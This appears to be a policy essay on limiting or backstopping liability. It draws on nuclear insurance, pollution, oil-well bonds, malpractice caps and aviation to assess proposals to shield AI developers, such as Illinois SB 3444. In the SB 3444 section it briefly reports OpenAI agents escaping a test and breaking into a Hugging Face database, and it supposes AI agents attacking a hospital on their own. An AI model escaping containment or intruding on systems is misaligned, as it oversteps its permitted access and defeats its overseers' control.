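Several bills in the mid-1980s would have allowed unequal charges, including a Senate bill that let the NRC reduce them for less hazardous plants, but Congress kept the charges equal. Unequal charges would require someone to rank the plants, and other owners would have to pay for each discount. But the insurers were already scoring plants for the first layer, and Dubin and Rothwell suggested using the same proportions for the second.

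### Operators as each other's inspectors

Equal charges do give operators a reason to care about one another's plants. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has the same 1-in-100,000 chance each year of the accident in the illustration. An owner of one reactor would pay an average of about $1,600 a year in retrospective charges for its own accidents and about $149,000 for accidents at the other 94. It would save about $800 a year by halving its own risk, and about $75,000 if every operator did the same.

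In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve standards. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and rate each plant. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare. The mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves has used the ratings in setting premiums, so a poor rating can raise an operator's premiums as well as embarrass it.

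Peer pressure doesn't always work quickly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the company that ran it to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

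The shared charge was probably not the main reason operators founded INPO. Congress had introduced the charge four years earlier without prompting them to create such a body, and in 1979 it was at most $5 million per reactor. No operator had to pay it after Three Mile Island, because private insurance covered all the claims. Operators had more to fear from regulators and the public, who could delay or close every plant in the country because of an accident at one, and a liability cap does not protect against that.

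American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the decades after 1980, so a cap on liability doesn't prevent an industry from becoming safer. But stricter rules, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, better equipment and experience could all have contributed, and nobody knows whether plants would have improved faster without a cap.

### Whether the government's promise attracted private insurance

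Defenders of the Act argue that an explicit government backstop can bring private insurers into a market they would otherwise avoid. Nuclear power was unattractive to insurers because losses could be enormous, there was little history on which to base a price, and there were few customers among whom to spread the risk. Under the Act, insurers knew the most they could lose on any accident. They formed a pool so that no single company had to bear a large loss, and the NRC's 2021 report credits this arrangement with more than sixty years of uninterrupted cover. Trout calls nuclear power a successful precedent and wants AI developers to carry compulsory insurance on a similar model.

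The insurance worked well at Three Mile Island. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for their living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend, and some families did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

Insurers offer $500 million of cover today, which is less after inflation than the $60 million they offered in 1957 (about $540 million in 2019 money). But they now offer it at more than fifty sites, whereas in 1957 the industry had hardly begun. The larger increase in private cover came from the operators, because Congress required them to promise the retrospective charges. It seems that the backstop helped keep insurers in the market, but that a legal duty on operators, rather than insurers' growing confidence, replaced most of the government's money.

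The order of payment probably mattered too. Operators had to buy all the private insurance they could get at a reasonable price before they could rely on the government, and the government's share shrank as private coverage grew. If the government had paid from the first dollar, operators would have had little reason to buy private insurance.

The original $560 million limit, with up to $500 million from the government, still applies to reactors of less than 100 megawatts. Companies are designing plants that combine several reactors of this size. Doane (2021), in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress*, warned that such a plant could produce as much electricity as a large reactor without having to join the shared fund. The NRC's staff thought the commission could correct this through its own rules if necessary. Unless it does, the operators of some of the newest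 designs will have a much lower limit than the rest of the industry and won't have to help pay for other operators' accidents.

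## Liability limits for polluters, oil drillers, aircraft makers and doctors

Courts and legislatures have sometimes changed liability for certain firms but not for similar ones, which never happened with large American reactors. Economists have used these changes to study factories, oil wells, hospitals and small aircraft. Less liability seems to have made factories and hospitals somewhat less careful, and more liability improved the record of small oil drillers. But accidents in old aircraft fell after the makers stopped being liable for them.

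### Parent companies and toxic waste

A company that owns a factory through a subsidiary normally can't lose more than it has put into the subsidiary. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the "owners or operators" of a contaminated site must pay to clean it up, but Congress didn't say when a parent company counts as an operator. Some federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states, held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others held it liable only if it had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A parent would no longer be liable for ordinary supervision, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, but would still be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself.

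A Superfund clean-up costs about $43 million on average. Suppose a subsidiary owns only $20 million, and equipment costing $3 million would cut the chance of such a clean-up by 10 percentage points. If the parent must pay whatever the subsidiary can't, the equipment saves the two companies an average of $4.3 million in clean-up costs, so they buy it. If the law protects the parent from that liability, the equipment saves them only $2 million, so they don't buy it.

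In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003 to see whether companies responded this way. About half the plants were in regions where the ruling gave parents more protection, and the rest were in regions where courts had already protected them. They mainly compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, which removes the effect of a parent's general troubles or a national change in the use of a chemical. They focused on waste released into the ground, because Superfund clean-ups mostly deal with that.

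Over the five years after the ruling, ground releases at the affected plants rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. The increase was about 17 per cent where the parent company was publicly traded. Plants without a parent, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase. Production and employment hardly changed, but plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to modify their equipment or processes to reduce pollution. The companies seem to have taken less care without increasing their activity. Most of the change came from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, as one would expect, since a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

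The size of the increase in pollution is uncertain. Nearly 85 per cent of the records show no ground release at all, while a few plants release enormous amounts. Akey and Appel dealt with this by adding one to each figure and taking its logarithm. On that scale, going from nothing to 100 pounds of waste counts nearly seven times as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds, although the second change adds a hundred times as much waste. Other economists later used the same data to estimate the change in the average quantity released. They found a fall of about 5 per cent, with a margin of error from a 27 per cent fall to a 25 per cent rise. So the ruling may have led more plants to pollute a little, but it is unclear from the data whether the total went up.

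The decline in equipment changes is firmer evidence, because the data show only whether a plant made a change, which avoids the problem with quantities. But the affected plants had been making more of these changes than the others before 1998, so some of the decline could be a return to normal.

Another federal law regulated how working plants handled their waste throughout this period. In the nuclear case, the Supreme Court reasoned that licensing would keep operators careful even with a cap on liability. If companies cut back on pollution control after *Bestfoods*, regulation did not fully replace the liability that the ruling removed.

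### Bonds for small oil drillers

Texas changed its law in the opposite direction in 2001, when it required drillers to buy coverage for damage that exceeded the value of their assets. This coverage often takes the form of a bond, a third party's guarantee to pay the state if the driller fails to plug its wells and clean up. More than 15 million Americans live within a mile of an oil or gas well, according to UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, and many wells belong to firms that run only one or a few. If a well contaminates the groundwater, a firm that small can go bankrupt and leave the damage to somebody else.

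Suppose a driller has $50,000 in assets and a leak would cost $500,000 to clean up. A better well lining costs $8,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If the price of the bond reflects the risk of a leak, whether the driller installs the lining depends on how large a bond it must buy.

| Bond required | Cost of a leak to the driller, including through the price of its bond | Yearly saving from the lining | Does it buy the lining? |
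|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $2,000 | No |
| $100,000 | $150,000 | $6,000 | No |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large producers responded to the Texas law. Large producers are a useful comparison because the law changed less for them, since they could already pay for most of the damage they might do. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger producers with better records. Some expensive production stopped, but the harm it did may have exceeded its value.

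The price of insurance probably accounted for much of the improvement. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage, so a firm with a bad record had to pay more or leave. Small firms as a group can improve because each drills more carefully or because the worst ones close, and either would protect the groundwater.

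The main weakness in the comparison is that the law also affected large producers indirectly, because they took over production from small ones. If large firms had more leaks as a result, the difference between the two groups would overstate the benefit to Texas as a whole. This is less worrying because the larger firms had better records.

Bonds have often been too small. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 oil companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas during one year of the pandemic, leaving many wells for the state to plug. Texas bases the size of a bond on how many wells a company has. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen on the largest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020, found that the drillers had bought $281 million of bonds against environmental liabilities they themselves estimated at $1.6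 billion. Those bonds covered less than a fifth of the cost, as does the $100,000 bond in the example, which is too small to change the driller's decision. Another estimate put the clean-up cost as high as $10.3 billion, of which the bonds would cover less than 3 per cent.

Regulators sometimes accept a company's own promise to pay for cleanup instead of a third party's guarantee. Texas allowed this practice, called self-bonding, for the coal company Luminant. When Luminant's parent, Energy Future Holdings, went bankrupt, officials had to scramble to get $1.1 billion for cleaning up the mines included in the bankruptcy deal. They succeeded, but Texas Observer's *Mine Games* reports that two years later the state was still accepting such promises from four other companies. A company's own promise adds nothing to what it would owe anyway, and it is worth least when the company is failing. The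 same would be true of an AI developer's promise to pay for any harm out of its future profits.

The right bond amount would also be much harder to estimate for an AI developer than for an oil driller. People have plugged thousands of wells and know roughly what it costs, but nobody has comparable records for the damage a new model could do.

### Damage caps and preventable harm in hospitals

American patients injured by bad treatment can claim for lost earnings, medical bills and "non-economic" harm such as pain. Many states have capped damages for non-economic harm. Supporters hope the caps will discourage defensive medicine, which *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes as unnecessary services that doctors provide because they fear being sued. A cap could save money without hurting anybody if fear of lawsuits produces only unnecessary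 services, but that fear might also prevent mistakes.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, tested this in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, lists them as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. Zabinski and Black compared hospitals there with hospitals in other states, before and after the caps. They counted harm that good care can usually prevent, such as an object left inside a patient after surgery or a bloodstream infection from a tube in a large vein. They found that such harm became more common in the states with caps.

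In the draft, Zabinski and Black reported that patient safety generally fell, but in the published paper they reported only an increase in certain non-fatal kinds of harm. Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, quotes the draft as attributing the decline to a "gradual relaxation of care" that affected both mistakes likely to bring a lawsuit and mistakes unlikely to. If a reduced threat of lawsuits were the cause, one might expect the largest increase in the mistakes that patients sue over. The even spread therefore leaves room for other explanations, although a hospital that responded by training its staff less thoroughly might well get worse at everything.

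A cap could also increase recorded harm without increasing actual harm, because doctors may be more willing to admit errors when they are less afraid of lawsuits. This seems less likely for infections, which show up in tests, than for minor slips during operations.

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. In an abstract for the University of Chicago Law School's *L&E Workshop*, Zabinski and Black themselves described earlier research on malpractice liability as having "weak, often null results". Lakdawalla and Seabury (2009), in *The Welfare Effects of Medical Malpractice Liability*, found that liability modestly reduces deaths among patients and that the lives saved are probably worth more than the cost. Jotwell's review counts nearly a dozen attempts to find out whether liability makes motorists drive more carefully, and describes the results as mixed. Unlike a surgeon, who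 doesn't share the patient's injury, a motorist may be hurt in a crash and so has a reason to be careful regardless of liability.

The kind of limit can matter as much as the amount. Under joint and several liability, an injured patient can collect the whole sum from any one of the parties at fault, usually the one with the most money. Some states changed this rule so that each party pays mainly for its own share. Research on births suggests that doctors then became more careful, performing fewer inappropriate caesareans and causing fewer preventable complications, because they could no longer rely on a hospital to pay for their mistakes. Attackers who use AI usually can't pay or can't be found, so a similar change is unlikely to make them more careful. It would mostly reduce the total that victims receive, because the developer would owe only its own share.

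### Why fewer old aircraft had accidents

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had helped drive the makers of small American aircraft close to ruin. Planes last for decades, and a maker could be sued over any aircraft it had ever built. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was more than 18 years old. About two-thirds of the fleet was already that old, so most owners immediately lost the right to sue.

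In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), a draft of an article published in 2012, Helland and Tabarrok compared older planes with younger ones before and after the law. An older plane's chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11 per cent relative to younger planes. The published article put the fall at 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The draft's estimate was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the law passed. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no fall. A stricter comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, suggested a fall of about 15 per cent but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

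Helland and Tabarrok argue that owners and pilots took more care once they could recover less money after an accident. Older planes flew far fewer hours at night, when crashes are more often fatal, and the share of planes in regular use fell by about 5 per cent. Precautions were recorded only for planes that had crashed, which are a biased sample because careful pilots crash less often. The researchers therefore looked at crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, where the pilot's precautions should have made little difference. After the law, pilots and owners in those crashes had taken about 10 per cent more of the recorded precautions, such as having the plane inspected, filing a flight plan and wearing a seat belt.

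The law's effect on serious accidents is less clear. The draft found a decline only in minor accidents. These made up 12 per cent of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce the overall decline, which Helland and Tabarrok considered too large a change. The draft's figure of 58 fewer deaths a year assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. Owners might also have reported fewer minor accidents once they had nobody to sue. However, Tabarrok's post on the published version says that major accidents without a mechanical failure also fell notably.

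The result also leaves out half of what liability is supposed to do. The chance of an accident depends on both the maker's care and the owner's, and every dollar the maker pays in compensation reduces the owner's loss by a dollar. Suppose an accident costs $1 million. An inspection costing the owner $600 a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, saving an average of $1,000 a year, and a safer design costing the maker $900 a year would cut it by 0.2 points, saving an average of $2,000.

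| Share of the loss the maker pays | Owner's yearly saving from the inspection | Maker's yearly saving from the design | Precautions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $0 | Inspection |
| 42% | $580 | $840 | Neither |
| Half | $500 | $1,000 | Safer design |
| All | $0 | $2,000 | Safer design |

No division of the loss leads both the owner and the maker to take precautions. The owner inspects only if the maker pays less than 40 per cent of the loss, and the maker improves the design only if it pays more than 45 per cent. A court could solve this by refusing compensation to owners who skipped the inspection, but it would have to find out who skipped it.

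The 1994 law avoided this problem for planes that already existed. If a maker had chosen the safer design while it was liable for half the loss, ending its liability 18 years later would encourage the owner to inspect the plane without undoing the design. For a plane not yet designed, ending the maker's liability altogether would lead the owner to inspect it but the maker to choose a less safe design, and accidents would become more likely. Helland and Tabarrok chose this case because the makers' care was fixed, so their result can't show that makers of new products stay careful without liability.

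### Whether victims of an AI attack could protect themselves

When factories and hospitals became less careful, the people at risk could do little to make up for it. A family living near a factory can't inspect its landfill, and a patient under anaesthetic can't check the surgeon's work. Pilots, however, could compensate for less careful aircraft makers. Congress seems to have recognised this difference in its 1994 law limiting aircraft makers' liability. According to AVweb's *GARA*, the law left makers liable for injuries to people who weren't aboard, such as those on the ground, and for accidents involving patients on medical flights. Neither group can choose an older plane's maintenance schedule or refuse to let it fly at night.

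A hospital facing an attacker with an AI model has some of the pilot's options. It can update its software, keep offline backups and practise working without computers. Its patients can do almost none of this, yet they may suffer most if an attack closes the emergency department. Because the hospital bears only part of the loss, it will tend to spend less on precautions than its patients would want. People targeted by fraud have more control, since they can ring back a supposed relative before sending money. In a biological attack, people can avoid crowds or accept a vaccine if there is one, but governments have to provide most of the protection.

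Even a hospital that could protect itself may not take many more precautions after developers' liability is limited, because its response depends on how much it had expected to recover from them. An aircraft owner who loses the right to recover half the loss has twice as much to gain from each precaution, while a hospital that had expected to recover 5 per cent has only about 5 per cent more to gain. In both cases, the maker or developer has no financial reason left to prevent the harm except what it could lose in other ways.

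For most victims of AI misuse, the figure may be closer to 5 per cent than to half. Before the 1994 law, about a third of small-aircraft accidents ended in litigation, even though everybody knew who had built the plane. A hospital would have to identify which model an unknown attacker had used, then show that he couldn't have done the same damage with a different one. Most hospitals probably plan their security without expecting a developer to pay, so a limit on liability would give them little reason to change their plans.

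Pilots also knew a good deal about the risks they faced. Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying their result widely because aviation is heavily regulated and safety information is easy to get. A small hospital may not learn that a new model can find flaws in its equipment until someone has exploited one. A hospital's precautions can also put others at risk, since an attacker who can't get into a well-defended hospital may try another, whereas inspecting one plane doesn't make other planes more likely to crash.

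AI developers differ from the makers of old aircraft because most of their decisions are still to come. The closest match to an old aircraft is a model whose weights are already public, since the developer can't withdraw it or make it safer. Ending liability for such a model would not change the original release, but it could change the next one if the developer expected the same treatment. Aircraft makers after 1994 still faced 18 years of claims on every new plane. An AI model may do most of its damage within a year or two of release, so a limit would save the developer much money only if it removed liability for that period.

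## Proposals to shield or rescue AI developers

Nobody knows what an American court would make a frontier developer pay if its model helped someone kill a hundred people or shut down a power grid. Victims would have to sue under state law, usually for negligence (failure to take reasonable care) or for a product defect. Courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's deliberate crime caused the harm, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. Many states bar claims for purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales during a blackout. A developer could also argue that the Constitution protects a model's answers as speech, or that it is covered by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from claims over what their users post.

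Judges have barely begun to consider these arguments. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the death of her son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge allowed claims that the app was a defective product and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. People attacked by a stranger who had used a model to plan the attack would probably have a harder case.

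This uncertainty already weakens the incentive to be careful. In the example of a public release that earns an extra $1 billion but adds five percentage points to the chance of a $30 billion attack, a developer sure to pay in full would expect to lose $1.5 billion, so it would not choose the release. If victims had only a one-in-five chance of winning, it would expect to lose $0.3 billion and would choose the release. A complete shield would remove that remaining expected loss, which would change the developer's decision only if the release earned less than an extra $0.3 billion. But managers may give a small chance of a ruinous judgment more weight than its average cost.

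### The shield in Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). The bill would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so the bill would remove liability for ordinary carelessness.

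A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or over $100 million of computing to train, must have caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

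The shield would not change a developer's liability when a human has intervened, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network. It might apply if AI agents attacked the hospital on their own. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The shield would cover an incident like that only if it did enough damage.

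The minimum has a strange effect. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer releases a model that helps someone contaminate buildings with a biological agent. Fewer than 100 people are injured, and the building owners prove their case.

| Property damage | Developer owes under ordinary liability | With a $1 billion cap | Under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
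| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |

Under a cap like the one for nuclear operators, a developer still pays up to the limit after the worst accidents, but under SB 3444 it would pay nothing once the damage reached $1 billion. If its engineers held the damage to $0.9 billion when it would otherwise have reached $1.1 billion, the company would owe $0.9 billion instead of nothing. Few companies would let an attack grow to avoid paying, and doing so deliberately would forfeit the shield, but a law meant to reduce catastrophes shouldn't make a larger one cheaper for the developer.

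Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) calls this a notable shift for a company that had largely defended itself against restrictive bills. OpenAI said the approach focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Consistent with that last aim, the law would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, and a developer could satisfy it by following another state's similar rules.

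Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that a transparency law should also hold developers accountable. Its opposition weakens the claim that frontier developers need a shield to operate, though a company may have commercial reasons to distinguish itself from a rival.

The Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then, on 22 May, sent the bill back to the Assignments committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page records no vote. The bill appears to have gone no further, and it will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027. Legislators did pass SB 315, which requires outside audits and incident reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, though this does not remove the claims they already have.

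Even if SB 3444 had passed, a developer would still have faced most of the claims from a nationwide catastrophe, because Illinois has only about 4 per cent of the American population and can't easily stop people elsewhere from suing under their own states' laws. The bill mattered more because other states or Congress might copy it.

### Which precautions the shield would still reward

The safety protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security. The developer must explain in it whether and how it will use outside assessors, but can decide not to use any. The developer also chooses the tests and thresholds, and the shield depends on whether it kept to them.

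Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden weakness that would help someone make a biological weapon. If it does, there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack that causes $20 billion of damage. The expected harm is $40 million. A test costs $5 million, and repairing the weakness, if there is one, costs $100 million, so testing and repairing costs $15 million on average. Assume that the developer could pay for all the damage, that victims can prove their case, and that a court would consider skipping the test careless but not reckless.

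| Rule | Average cost of testing and repairing | Average liability if the developer doesn't test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $15 million | $40 million | Yes |
| SB 3444, with the test left out of the protocol | $15 million | Nothing | No |
| SB 3444, with the test in the protocol | $15 million | $40 million | Yes |

The shield gives the developer a strong reason to run every test it has promised, because skipping one exposes it to the full claim. It also gives the developer a reason to promise less testing.

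If the developer does test and finds the weakness, it will make the repair, because releasing the model anyway would probably be reckless and carry an expected liability of $400 million, four times the cost of the repair. The shield therefore preserves the incentive to deal with known dangers but weakens the incentive to look for unknown ones. This is worrying for frontier models because developers often learn what these models can do only by testing them. A court might call it reckless to skip a test that every other developer runs, so the incentive to look is probably weakest for new kinds of danger, which other developers may not yet test for.

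A recklessness test can also discourage staff from discussing risks frankly. Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10 per cent. After a disaster, victims could cite such an estimate as evidence that the company knew the risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff not to write one down. Ordinary negligence cases create this problem too, but under SB 3444 the company's knowledge could determine whether victims received any compensation.

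The bill also makes the shield conditional on following the protocol "prior to the release", even though the protocol must describe how the developer will monitor its model for critical harm. A developer that cut its monitoring team after release could apparently keep its protection unless the cut was reckless. Yet monitoring may be the only way to notice that a model that passed its tests is helping someone with a weapon.

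A developer can also skip the new protocol and report if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. This exemption is sensible for a single minor update but less so for a series of updates that each look minor. It is also easier to claim for a developer that tests little, because that developer will foresee few differences.

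The Illinois bill's shield would mostly have rewarded the largest developers for precautions they were already taking. California's law on frontier models has required them to publish safety frameworks and reports since January 2026, and following another state's similar framework would have counted as compliance in Illinois. A developer with a suitable protocol could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to federal testing in 2024 and signed the European code in 2025.

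A better conditional shield could make some developers more careful than liability does. Suppose the expected harm is again $40 million, from a 0.2 per cent chance of a $20 billion attack, but the developer owns only $5 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. Screening its customers would cost $8 million and prevent a quarter of the attacks, reducing the expected harm by $10 million. If the developer had to pay for any harm regardless of fault, screening would reduce its own expected loss by only a quarter, or $2.5 million, so it would not screen. If screening brought complete protection from liability, the developer would avoid the whole $10 million loss, so it would screen.

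Negligence law can have a similar effect, since a careful developer owes nothing, but developers can't know in advance what a jury will consider careful. A published list of precautions would remove that doubt. This is the best argument for a conditional shield, but it holds only if someone other than the developer writes the list, updates it as models change and checks compliance. Victims of attacks that happen despite the precautions would still get nothing from the developer, so the government would need another way to compensate them.

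### Federal proposals in both directions

SB 3444 was only one of several proposals in 2026 to change what developers owe.

| Proposal | Effect on claims against developers | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bars claims for critical harms if the developer meets the conditions | No recorded vote; returned to the Assignments committee in May |
| White House framework, March | Limits state penalties for misuse by third parties | Recommendations to Congress, not law |
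| Senator Blackburn's draft, March | Adds a federal duty of care and liability | Not law |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Leaves common-law claims in place | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Adds fines, with no general shield for developers | Not law; Trahan is rewriting it |

The White House framework recommended that states not penalise developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. If "penalise" covers only fines and prosecutions, victims could still sue. If it also covers damages, the proposal would protect developers in many cases that SB 3444 does not cover, such as a criminal's attack on a hospital, and would not require 100 victims or a published report. Congress would have to settle the meaning in a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that neither the framework nor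 the administration's other attempts to override state AI laws had produced a statute by late November.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would increase liability. According to a law firm's summary, Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the bill would require developers and the businesses that deploy their models to prevent foreseeable harm, and make them liable if they did not. It would also repeal Section 230 and keep generally applicable law, including judge-made common law. The duty to prevent foreseeable harm would help victims who now have to persuade a court that a developer owed them any care. They would still have to prove that the model contributed to their loss.

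In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach with a draft bill that would have blocked, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists common-law remedies among the things the bill would leave alone, so a victim could still sue for negligence. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

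In July the two representatives introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers all nine sections and mentions no shield for developers. The Act would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation of its rules on reporting and outside assessment. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, at most about 7 per cent of revenue for a developer in the Act's largest category. But the fine is due whether or not anyone has been hurt, so it can influence even a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying that order could cost $10 million a day.

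The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves some doubt about whether it would block ordinary lawsuits. It would stop states from enforcing any "requirement" that puts new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It protects generally applicable laws, which should include negligence, but unlike the June summary, the clause doesn't name common-law remedies. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that "requirements" in a law on medical devices included common-law duties. A developer might cite that ruling to argue that a jury can't punish it for failing to publish a warning. The clause on generally applicable laws gives victims a good reply, but naming common-law claims in the bill would avoid the argument.

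The Act does shield the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small assessment firms would risk a claim for billions of dollars. But an assessor that can't lose a negligence case has less reason to challenge the company that hires it. It could still lose its licence, and victims could still sue the developer, so this shield should do less damage than one for the developer.

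Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter rules, though she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) say that Obernolte had not endorsed the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so from January they will control which bills advance. Keith (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026) wrote on 2 December that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

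### The Treasury Secretary's refusal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption for AI developers in September 2026. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he urged the House Financial Services Committee not to give them a "blank check on liability". He said developers were asking for one, and that making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. He repeated the point on CNBC on 21 September, saying that developers could slow down whenever they wanted.

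Bessent may have combined two different requests. A few days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies. The waiver sounds like protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Such protection would not stop an injured person from suing. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 fits Bessent's complaint much better.

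An antitrust waiver could reduce risk by letting AI companies agree to delay their models. A company that fears losing customers if it delays alone may be willing to wait if its competitors do too. But companies could also use these meetings to fix prices or keep out new competitors, which is a reason to keep the waiver narrow.

Bessent's position also sits awkwardly with the White House framework, which would protect developers from some state penalties.

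### OpenAI and the federal backstop

An earlier dispute was about protecting lenders to AI companies. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal guarantee, which she called a "backstop", could lower the cost of financing AI chips and let companies borrow a larger share of the money. OpenAI was then planning to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. Within hours she withdrew the word and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed.

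Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. Reporters soon found a letter of 27 October in which OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit to data centres and to give manufacturers grants, loans or loan guarantees. These measures would have lowered OpenAI's costs, but they did not include a promise to repay OpenAI's own debts.

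A guarantee of this kind works like the bank guarantees described earlier. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and, ignoring interest, will be worth either $13 billion or $5 billion with equal chance. It is a bad investment because it is worth only $9 billion on average. Without a guarantee, lenders would provide $6 billion and demand $7 billion if the project succeeds, because they would recover only $5 billion if it fails. The owner would put in the other $4 billion and get back $3 billion on average, so it doesn't build.

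With a full government guarantee, lenders might provide $9 billion and ask only for their money back. The owner puts in $1 billion and expects to get back $2 billion, so it builds the project. The government expects to pay $2 billion. A fee that covered this cost would make the project unattractive to the owner again.

The most direct result of protecting an AI developer's lenders from losses is too many data centres. The extra computing power could let the developer train stronger models sooner, and its lenders would have less reason to ask whether a reckless release might bankrupt it. Lenders probably worry much more about commercial failure than about a lawsuit, so the loss of their scrutiny may matter less for safety than the extra computing power.

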